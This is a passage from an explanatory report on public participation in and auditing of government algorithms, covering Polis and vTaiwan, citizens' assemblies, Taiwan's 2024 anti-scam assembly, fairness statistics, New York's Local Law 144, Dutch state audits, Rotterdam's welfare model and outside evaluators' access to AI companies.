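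Gelauff's results suggest that this is a practical problem. Polis updates its groups while people are still voting, and each calculation starts from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched in only 70 of 112 conversations. The new groupings are not necessarily better, but an official who announces that "the public is divided into two camps" may be describing a division produced by the calculation.

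Other scoring rules avoid some of these problems. Remesh, a commercial platform, usually starts with groups that the organiser has specified, and ranks a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses this rule to draft policies. The rule would also rank the phone call first in the example, but it would rank the even split higher in Blair's example. Blair and colleagues propose dropping the single grouping. One of their measures scores a proposal by taking every other statement in turn, dividing people by whether they approve of it, and averaging how well the proposal does across these divisions. In their tests, its rankings were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

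A better rule may be harder for the public to check. *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* (Boehmer, 2024) describes this as a dilemma for voting algorithms generally, and suggests at least telling people how close a result was and what would have changed it. An agency using Polis could publish each group's support next to the total and rank the proposals under several rules. A proposal that leads under all of them has solid support. If the order changes with the rule, officials should say so rather than present one list as what the public wants.

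### vTaiwan's record

Taiwan was the first country to use Polis nationally. After mass protests in 2014, the government asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to create a consultation process for national issues. The result, vTaiwan, combined Polis with meetings. Its first test came in August 2015 and concerned how to regulate Uber, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*.

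Audrey Tang, who worked on vTaiwan and later became digital minister, wrote that the participants began in four groups, which soon merged into two; Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* gives a translated extract. After the vTaiwan consultation, regulations allowed Uber to operate through rental-car companies from 2017, but this arrangement lasted about two years. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) reports that an amendment overturned the regulations in June 2019, amid strong pressure from the taxi industry. In *Service Continues*, Uber, which had an obvious interest in the matter, complained that the transport ministry had excluded drivers, rental firms and consumers from its consultation on the change. Uber gave in that October but stayed in Taiwan and, Taiwan News reports, began working with the taxi industry.

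The 26 pieces of national legislation that admirers often credit to vTaiwan included drafts that parliament had not passed, judging by Tang's reply when researchers asked about the number in January 2020. Tang said that a few had moved from draft to law, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2020).

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said that the platform had not handled a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously because the government did not have to adopt its recommendations. Noveck quotes Hsu in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and finds the same weakness in Madrid, where residents submitted 28,000 proposals to an online platform and only one became policy. The Computational Democracy Project still describes vTaiwan as government-run, but more recent notes, *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025), quote People Powered,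 which says it is run entirely by volunteers with no direct government support.

The volunteers have since found a more modest use for Polis. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in which the online votes produced five opinion groups. The organisers then built face-to-face discussions around the statements that divided people. Here the map helps to set an agenda, and its technical flaws matter less because people can dispute it.

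### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly first invite a large random sample of people. Most do not reply, and those who do differ from the rest, so the organisers draw a second sample from the volunteers, stratified to match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members then read briefing material, question experts with opposing views, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

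An assembly costs far more per person than Polis, but its members learn about the subject before they vote. Governments can combine the two, as Austria did in 2022, when its climate assembly met over six weekends and more than 5,000 people gave their views in five Polis conversations.

Few assemblies have dealt with AI in public services. In 2019 researchers in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator ran two citizens' juries, which are smaller versions of an assembly, with 18 members each. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021. Over five days the jurors considered whether accuracy or explanations mattered more when an AI system could not provide both. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and for deciding which offenders should enter rehabilitation, they valued explanations at least as much as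 accuracy. The regulator drew on the juries for its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Because the jurors had answered set questions, they did not produce a list of recommendations to adopt or reject.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public in 2020 to consider face recognition and other biometric technology. They made 30 recommendations, including stronger regulation and independent oversight. The government had not commissioned the work and did not have to reply, so there is no official count of how many recommendations it adopted. An agency that runs an assembly should publish this count, along with its decision on each recommendation and the date of any change.

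### Taiwan's 2024 assembly and online scams

The boldest claims made for any assembly are about one that Taiwan held online on 23 March 2024. It discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. Although it didn't cover the government's own software, it shows how hard it is to trace an assembly's influence.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, less than 1 percent. From these they selected participants to match the population in gender, age and place of residence. They recruited about 50 digital professionals separately, through companies and online networks. In all, 447 people attended in 44 groups. The sample was still lopsided. About 88 percent had at least a college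 education, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet at work, compared with the organisers' target of 54 percent. An agency consulting on a benefits system should stratify by education and by experience of claiming benefits, or it will mostly hear from people the system does not affect.

Deliberation changed some opinions considerably. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83.1 to 55.6 percent. Support for heavy fines on platforms that harm the reliability of information by misusing AI fell only 4.4 points, to 85.5 percent.

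The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Taipei Times (2024) reports that parliament passed the new laws within two months, without much debate, and left ministries to write the detailed rules. The digital ministry says only that the assembly's opinions "correspond to" the draft anti-fraud law, but Tang says that all three of the participants' ideas became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025. In another talk, Tang says the assembly's ideas included making platforms liable for the full damage from scams and slowing down connections to their videos, but neither idea appears in the ministry's detailed account of the assembly.

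Taiwan had also begun requiring platforms to verify advertisers before the assembly met. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), found that a 2023 law required them to verify anyone advertising financial products. The government extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024 because it was dissatisfied with the response from Meta, Facebook's owner. The assembly may have made a tougher law easier to pass, but the government was already moving towards one.

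The results are just as hard to attribute to the assembly. The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut advertisements for investment scams by 96 percent and for impersonation scams by 94 percent. Meta's internal tests in Taiwan and other places with such rules found that verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 percent. Both could be right, because the ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period, during which the ministry also scanned advertisements with its own AI and fined Meta. Meta's documents also show that advertisements blocked in Taiwan ran more often in other countries, whose residents had no seats in the assembly.

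### Experiments that build public judgement into AI

Even when a government accepts the public's advice, somebody has to translate it into software. Three research projects have tried to shorten that step.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, let people design a rule for allocating donated food. A charity in Pittsburgh had to decide which organisation should receive each donation, weighing distance against need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors. The researchers used these choices to model each person's priorities, and participants could also write their own scoring rules.

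For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A recipient earns more points the higher a model places it, and the software recommends the recipients with the most points. The participants set the weight of each group's votes, giving staff 46 percent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. In tests on past donations, the rule distributed food more fairly than the charity's staff had. Participants also felt the models represented their beliefs.

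This project is the closest of the three to a government allocation system. An agency could use something like it to order a waiting list, because people can state priorities. It would suit fraud detection less well, because people comparing two files cannot tell which applicant made an error. Whoever sets the groups' weights also has a lot of power.

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, turned the statements with the broadest support into principles, and trained a model on them. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles, about half of which overlapped with the public's. The two models performed equally well in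 language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The experiment showed that a public vote can shape a working model without making it less capable. It had little practical influence. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the clauses in training a model it released. Developers also made many choices in turning the vote into a model, such as how to merge and reword statements, so an agency using this method should publish the original statements next to the final text.

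In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software picks the winner of this simulated vote. Members criticise the winning statement, and the language model revises it.

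More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. The machine also does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a false claim about how many claimants commit fraud. The machine would be most useful for drafting recommendations in an assembly that has already heard evidence.

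The most useful follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has examined the tools. Gelauff notes that two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, no longer use Polis's calculation engine. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory method than by one from Polis. Governments continue to adopt Polis. Britain's Department for Education had its own version in 2025 and 2026, and Hawaii used another for its work on economic recovery.

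### How much authority the result has

Arnstein's ladder describes how much say people have in general. The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues is more exact for a single decision, because it identifies which parts of the decision an authority has given up. The examples below apply it to a welfare agency.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The agency sets its own limit on wrongful flags |
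| L1 | Informs the agency, which decides when to ask and how to interpret the answer | An assembly says the current limit is too high |
| L2 | Produces a complete rule that takes effect unless the agency vetoes it by a procedure set beforehand | An assembly sets the limit at two wrongful flags for each serious error found |
| L3 | Produces a binding rule, provided it is feasible | The same rule, without a veto |
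| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the agency | Any plan to score households triggers an assembly |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes run | Public bodies that check one another control the triggers and procedures |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. Taiwan's 2024 assembly and vTaiwan also belong there, since the government was free to choose which proposals to adopt. A duty to respond makes ignoring the public more embarrassing but does not raise a process to L2, where the public's rule takes effect if the agency does nothing. Participants at L2 therefore have to write rules specific enough to take effect by default, such as a limit on wrongful flags rather than "be fair to applicants".

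A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to a process that is easy to manipulate or whose participants are unrepresentative or poorly informed. For these reasons, an open Polis conversation should probably stay at L1. A well-run assembly could reasonably have L2 authority over which data an agency may use or how many errors it may make. Courts would still need the power to strike down a rule that violated someone's rights.

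### Manipulation of public input

The simplest distortion is unequal turnout, which can occur even when everyone answers honestly. Anyone with the link can join an open consultation, so the people with the most time and the strongest opinions are likely to dominate. Paying participants and inviting people through benefits offices would help. The agency should also publish how the participants compare with the people the system affects, and report claimants' answers separately.

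Organisers can steer the result by setting the agenda. If Amsterdam had asked residents only which variables Smart Check should use, they could not have told the city to abandon it, as the Participation Council did. Organisers can also steer the result by writing the opening statements and choosing which of the participants' statements to accept. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, participants submitted about 37,000 statements, and organisers rejected some 45 percent of them, though the share in a typical conversation was lower. Participants never learn whether the organiser accepted their statement. Many of the rejected statements were presumably duplicates or abuse, but outsiders cannot easily tell. The agency could let the oversight body write the opening statements and publish every rejected statement with a reason.

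The software also affects which statements people see, because Polis normally shows popular ones more often. At ten votes each, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposes. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements roughly equal priority, so consultations from that period are not quite comparable with others. Participants may also see results while they are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that this draws criticism, because people may be swayed by how others voted. Hiding the results until voting closes would prevent this.

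Fake participants are a more serious threat. Polis normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can vote again as a new person. Small groups are especially vulnerable because the score gives them so much influence. Suppose ten fake accounts in the welfare consultation vote like the group of 18 on everything else, but support bank checks and oppose the phone call. If the groups otherwise stay the same, the score for bank checks rises from 0.36 to 0.51 and the score for the phone call falls from 0.39 to 0.26. The same ten accounts in the larger group would produce a near tie, with bank checks at 0.37 and the phone call at 0.35.

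Taiwan's assembly was better protected, since most participants came from a random sample of phone numbers and all took part in live discussions. The protection was weaker for the digital professionals, who were recruited separately, because an interested company could have encouraged its staff to sign up. For online voting, an agency can send single-use codes to a random sample, or have a separate organisation verify identities without passing on names, since claimants who fear the welfare office will not vote candidly if it can see their answers. Analysts should also check for bursts of identical votes and test whether removing them changes the result.

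Language models make it easy to produce thousands of plausible comments in different voices. A random sample limits the damage because uninvited accounts cannot vote. In an open consultation, the agency should treat the number of similar comments as weak evidence of public opinion and look for arguments or facts it had not considered.

AI can also persuade real participants. The risk is probably greatest shortly before and during the vote, because opinions that shift then may not have time to revert before the agency counts them. Half of the conversations in Gelauff's study lasted 11 days or less, and a vendor could easily send both supporters and doubters to a persuasive chatbot in that time.

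Campaigning is a normal part of politics, so banning persuasion would be neither practical nor desirable. In an assembly, organisers can give all sides equal time, disclose who supplied the evidence, and have members question any AI-generated argument together, with experts present. For an online vote, the agency can survey a random sample before the campaign begins and again several weeks after voting closes. If support for a proposal jumped during the vote and has since fallen back, the agency should ask the public again before acting on it.

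## Auditing a system

An assembly could tell a welfare agency to accept no more than two wrongful flags for each serious error it finds. Someone outside the agency should then count the wrongful flags. An auditor who neither built nor runs the system examines it against stated criteria. How much the auditor can find depends on terms that a law or contract sets before the audit begins.

### What an audit right contains

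Anyone drafting an audit right, or judging an existing one, needs answers to six questions:

- Who may start an audit, and can the agency refuse?
- What may the auditor see?
- By which standard does the auditor judge the system?
- Who chooses and pays the auditor?
- Which findings become public, and when?
- Who has to act on them?

The faults an auditor can find depend on what the auditor has access to. An auditor who sees only the outputs can submit invented applicants, change one fact at a time and see whether the score changes. Counting wrongful flags requires real case records, including what investigators later found. The code and the trained model help to explain why a group gets more flags. For example, the Dutch childcare model's list of risk factors would have shown an auditor that it included citizenship. But an auditor would have had to interview staff and watch them work to discover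 that the officials who reviewed high scores never learned the reasons for them, because the code would not show this.

Auditors need a standard to measure a system against, which may be a legal prohibition, a limit on errors or a checklist of good practice. Without one, they produce figures that nobody has to act on. Auditors rarely have the power to stop a system, so the rules that grant the right to audit should name a body that must respond to the findings by a set date, and specify whether the system keeps running in the meantime.

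### Who does the auditing

| Auditor | Who starts the audit | Usual access | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own audit office | Agency managers | Everything, including staff | The agency | Managers can keep the report to themselves |
| A commissioned firm | The agency or vendor | Whatever the contract allows | The agency or vendor | The firm wants to be hired again |
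| A state auditor | The auditor | Whatever the statute allows | The legislature | It reaches few systems and usually cannot order changes |
| Journalists, researchers or charities | They do | Whatever they can obtain | They or their funders | They depend on cooperation, records laws or leaks |

An agency's own auditors can test a system every month, but their work is not a check as defined here, because they answer to the agency's head. Britain's welfare department analysed the fairness of its own fraud model, and the public saw the analysis only because a charity requested it. Auditors hired from outside are formally separate from the agency, but their contract limits what they examine. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's Smart Check before the pilot revealed problems with the system.

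A state auditor has the best combination of independence and access, but not enough staff to examine hundreds of systems. It could let agencies do routine testing, redo a random sample of their tests, and investigate in depth where the results differ. Outsiders would still be useful because they can examine systems the auditor did not choose.

### Counting wrongful flags by group

Suppose a pilot includes 1,200 honest applicants, 1,000 in group A and 200 in group B. The model flags 80 people in group A (8 percent) and 24 in group B (12 percent). The gap is 4 percentage points, and honest applicants in group B are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

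Chance could account for this, because group B is so small that each person moves its rate by half a point. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary between pilots of the same size:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.0245, or about 2.5 percentage points

The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, here from −0.8 to 8.8 points. The equivalent interval for the ratio is 0.98 to 2.3. The pilot is therefore compatible both with equal treatment and with honest members of group B being more than twice as likely as those in group A to be flagged. If the model treated both groups alike, roughly 7 pilots in 100 would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

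The agency could truthfully say it found no statistically significant difference, even as its critics truthfully said that the model flagged honest people in group B 50 percent more often. The pilot was too small to show whether the gap is real. Even if the true gap were exactly 4 points, a pilot of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

If the audit covered four times as many applicants and the flag rates stayed the same, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.9, which excludes equal treatment (a ratio of 1). Most of the extra applicants should come from group B, because doubling that group would reduce the margin of error on the gap from 4.8 points to 3.6, while doubling group A would reduce it only to 4.7.

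The calculation also requires knowing which applicants are honest, including those the model did not flag. An agency can learn this from the same random sample it uses to estimate the base rate, ideally checked by investigators who have not seen the scores.

An audit's result also depends on what the auditor counts. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring, American regulators treat a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. In the pilot, 92 percent of group A and 88 percent of group B are not flagged. The ratio is 0.96, so the model passes. If the auditor instead compares the shares that are flagged, 8 percent divided by 12 percent is 0.67, and the model fails. An auditor who may choose the measure after seeing the data can therefore pass or fail the same model.

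### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with unlimited data, a model usually cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. For example, the hypothetical fraud model from the discussion of adoption catches 70 percent of serious errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of honest applicants. Suppose an agency uses it on two groups of 1,000 people, where 10 percent of applications in the first group and 30 percent in the second contain serious errors.

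Honest people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. But only 28 percent of flags are correct in the first group, compared with 60 percent in the second, as in the earlier table of base rates. An official who treats all flags alike will be unfairly suspicious of people in the first group.

The agency could try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. For 60 percent of flags in the first group to be correct while the model still catches 70 of that group's 100 errors, it could wrongly flag only about 47 of the 900 honest applicants, or 5 percent. Honest people in the second group would then be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as those in the first. Another definition of fairness requires flagging an equal share of each group. The original model fails that too, since it flags 25 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other.

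This conflict became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a risk score that courts use. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that when the groups' underlying rates differ, no score can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of a flag, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

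For benefit fraud, the share of honest people wrongly flagged should probably come first, because it measures an innocent claimant's risk. The share of flags that are correct matters too, especially if a flag stops payments. Auditors should also question the underlying error rates, because officials who have searched one group harder for years will have recorded more errors in it. No calculation can settle which measure to prefer, so lawmakers or a public body should choose one before the audit and require the auditor to report the others as well.

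### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits on a large scale. It covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and race, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

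The auditor reports an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. That share is a poor guide if an employer interviews only the top few percent. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

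In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the required documents. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

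The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send to applicants later.

The 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

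The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have an incentive to do this, because a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published figures could cost far more.

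In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some auditors had used test data instead of the employer's own records, and many reports lacked the sex or race of some applicants.

Missing demographic data can hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If 30 of those were women who were all rejected, and the other 20 were men of whom 10 advanced, the true ratio would be 0.69, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal such a breach.

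#### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same material. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells audits of hiring systems, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

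The 17 potential breaches concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. They don't show how many employers ignored the law, because the department checked only companies that had published audits. It took the names of all 32 from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office, but it declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to do this. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power but rarely used it.

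Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a new commissioner with more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, reports that a separate follow-up by the Comptroller in August found that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools.

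#### How discretion undid the law

The main problem is how the city's rules define a covered tool, and more inspectors will not solve it. The rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how each describes the way its managers use it. A job seeker cannot see how much weight a manager gives a score, and the law provides no way to challenge the employer's account.

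Everything else in the law depends on each employer's private judgement of whether it is exempt. The department waited for complaints, but candidates don't complain about a tool they have never been told of. Employers with poor results had the most reason to decide they were exempt. American federal agencies can exempt themselves in the same way by saying that a score was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

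A better law would cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much the employer says it relies on it. It would also require every employer above a certain size to file a short declaration of whether it uses such software, with a penalty for a false answer. Failing to file would then be a breach. Vendors could give their customer lists to the regulator, which could compare them with the declarations.

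Employers would object that broad coverage includes trivial tools, and audits do cost money. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring software even without enforcement. That does not necessarily help candidates, since nobody has to audit the people who read applications instead. But a declaration takes minutes, and the law could require full audits only for tools that reject people or decide who gets an interview.

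### State auditors in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance for parliament, can audit an agency's system without waiting for the agency to decide that it is covered. In 2021 the court published a framework for examining algorithms, *Understanding algorithms*, after finding that the government paid more attention to its own interests than to citizens'. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, security and ethics.

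The Court then applied it to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the basic requirements, including one that matches traffic fines to number plates and one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced software that judges passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the software worked. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

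The Court had picked systems with a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse, so its finding that two-thirds were deficient cannot be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. The loose access controls show the value of examining the organisation as well as the model, since no test of outputs would have uncovered them.

The Court can recommend changes but cannot order them. The minister responsible for digital policy promised to act. In a news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. One benefits agency had done so, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

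Two years later the Court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. According to *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals. They had assessed the risks of fewer than half of the systems. The Court also concluded that the organisations had an incentive to class their systems as low-risk, because European law sets stricter requirements for riskier ones.

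The newest work by the Netherlands Court of Audit examines single systems in more depth. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in May 2026, covers iTrechter, a police algorithm that searches data from roadside cameras for patterns of movement that resemble a known type of crime. Officers then decide whether to stop the car. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

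Two of the gaps are serious. The police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for this kind of processing. They also do not record what happens after a hit, so nobody can calculate how many hits led officers to a criminal and how many led them to stop an innocent driver. Good paperwork on 48 risks cannot make up for the lack of these figures, which are the most important measure of the system's effect on the public. A companion audit, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), calls for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use to check strategic goods passing through the country.

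Inspectors who look at results can find faults that critics did not expect. Researchers had warned the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 that the probation service's risk algorithm used postcodes, which could lead to ethnic profiling. When government inspectors examined the algorithm, they thought its worst error was underestimating the risk of reoffending, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports. That error endangers the public more than the people being scored, so an audit that checked only for discrimination could have missed it.

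### Rotterdam's welfare model

Before Amsterdam opened Smart Check to journalists, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained almost complete access to a similar model in Rotterdam. Rotterdam used it from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Accenture, a consulting firm, built the first version. The journalists sent records requests to authorities across Europe. Most refused to explain their systems in detail, but Rotterdam eventually released the source code, the trained model and the data behind it.

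The model scored each person on 315 characteristics, among them age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could run profiles through it and change one characteristic at a time. Being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch raised the score. They published the results in March 2023 and also interviewed people who had been investigated.

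An ordinary records request could not have produced this result. A list of variables shows that language is an input, but an auditor needs the working model to find out how much language matters and how it combines with the other variables. The method is limited because changing one fact about an invented person shows only how the score responds to that change, while real groups differ in many ways at once. To learn how often the city wrongly investigated single mothers, for example, an auditor also needs accurate records of how their cases ended.

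Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office criticised it, so the journalists' work did not cause the suspension. An agency that fears applicants will game a model in use has much less reason to keep a retired one secret. The law could therefore require agencies to store every version they use, give state auditors immediate access, and release the model to researchers when its use ends. The training data would need more protection, because welfare case files can identify people even without their names.

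### Obstacles and remedies

Vendors' claims to trade secrets obstruct audits as well as registers. In New York, employers and the auditors they hired usually lacked direct access to the vendor's model and training data. A contract that requires public disclosure can require access for auditors too. An auditor can read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates but not the code.

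Privacy law also makes it harder to test for discrimination, because an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity or disability, which agencies often have good reasons not to record. A national statistics office can match case files to data it already holds and return only totals. Amsterdam gave only totals to the journalists who tested Smart Check.

Auditors also have a reason to please whoever hires them. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still picks and pays them. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that gives the most flattering result. A regulator could collect fees from all the agencies or employers it covers, assign auditors at random, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work. Field experiments with other kinds of audit suggest that changes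 like these improve honesty.

Recent arrangements at two AI companies show that an evaluator's access and its right to publish are separate matters. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements, announced that November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

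Public agencies could likewise give auditors the right to publish without a veto, which many commissioned auditors lack. Agencies should set the grounds for redaction and the maximum delay in advance, and let someone else settle disputes about both. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change, while Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their evaluators by choice.

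An audit can go out of date within weeks if the agency retrains the model, moves the threshold for a flag or starts using the score for something new. Each report should identify the exact version and settings that the auditor tested. The agency should rerun a fixed set of test cases after every change. If the results move by more than an agreed amount, it should tell the auditor, which would trigger a new audit. Old reports should also stay public. Gerchick and colleagues found New York employers and auditors replacing the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so people couldn't see whether a tool had become more or less biased unless somebody had saved a copy.

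## Human review, reasons and appeal in a single case

An audit may find that an agency wrongly refuses one applicant in ten, but it does not reverse those refusals. Each one is usually corrected only if the applicant complains.

Suppose a woman applies for a rent benefit in the month she sells her car for €3,000. The agency's software classifies the payment as wages, calculates that she earns more than the €1,800 limit, and recommends a refusal. An official accepts the recommendation, and the agency writes to tell her that she does not meet the income conditions. The sale contract would prove that the refusal is wrong.

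### From the refusal letter to a corrected record

She first needs notice that software assessed her income. A line on the agency's website about "automated tools" is too vague, because she cannot tell whether the agency used one on her claim. The letter should give the system's name as listed in the register, so that she or an adviser can look it up.

She also needs reasons: the facts the agency relied on, the rule it applied, and how they led to a refusal. "We recorded monthly wages of €3,000, and the limit is €1,800" would let her spot the mistake at once. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for fuller explanations that cover the system's purpose, the specific data and how the organisation used that data to reach the result. It also calls for organisations to explain significant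 decisions without waiting for a request.

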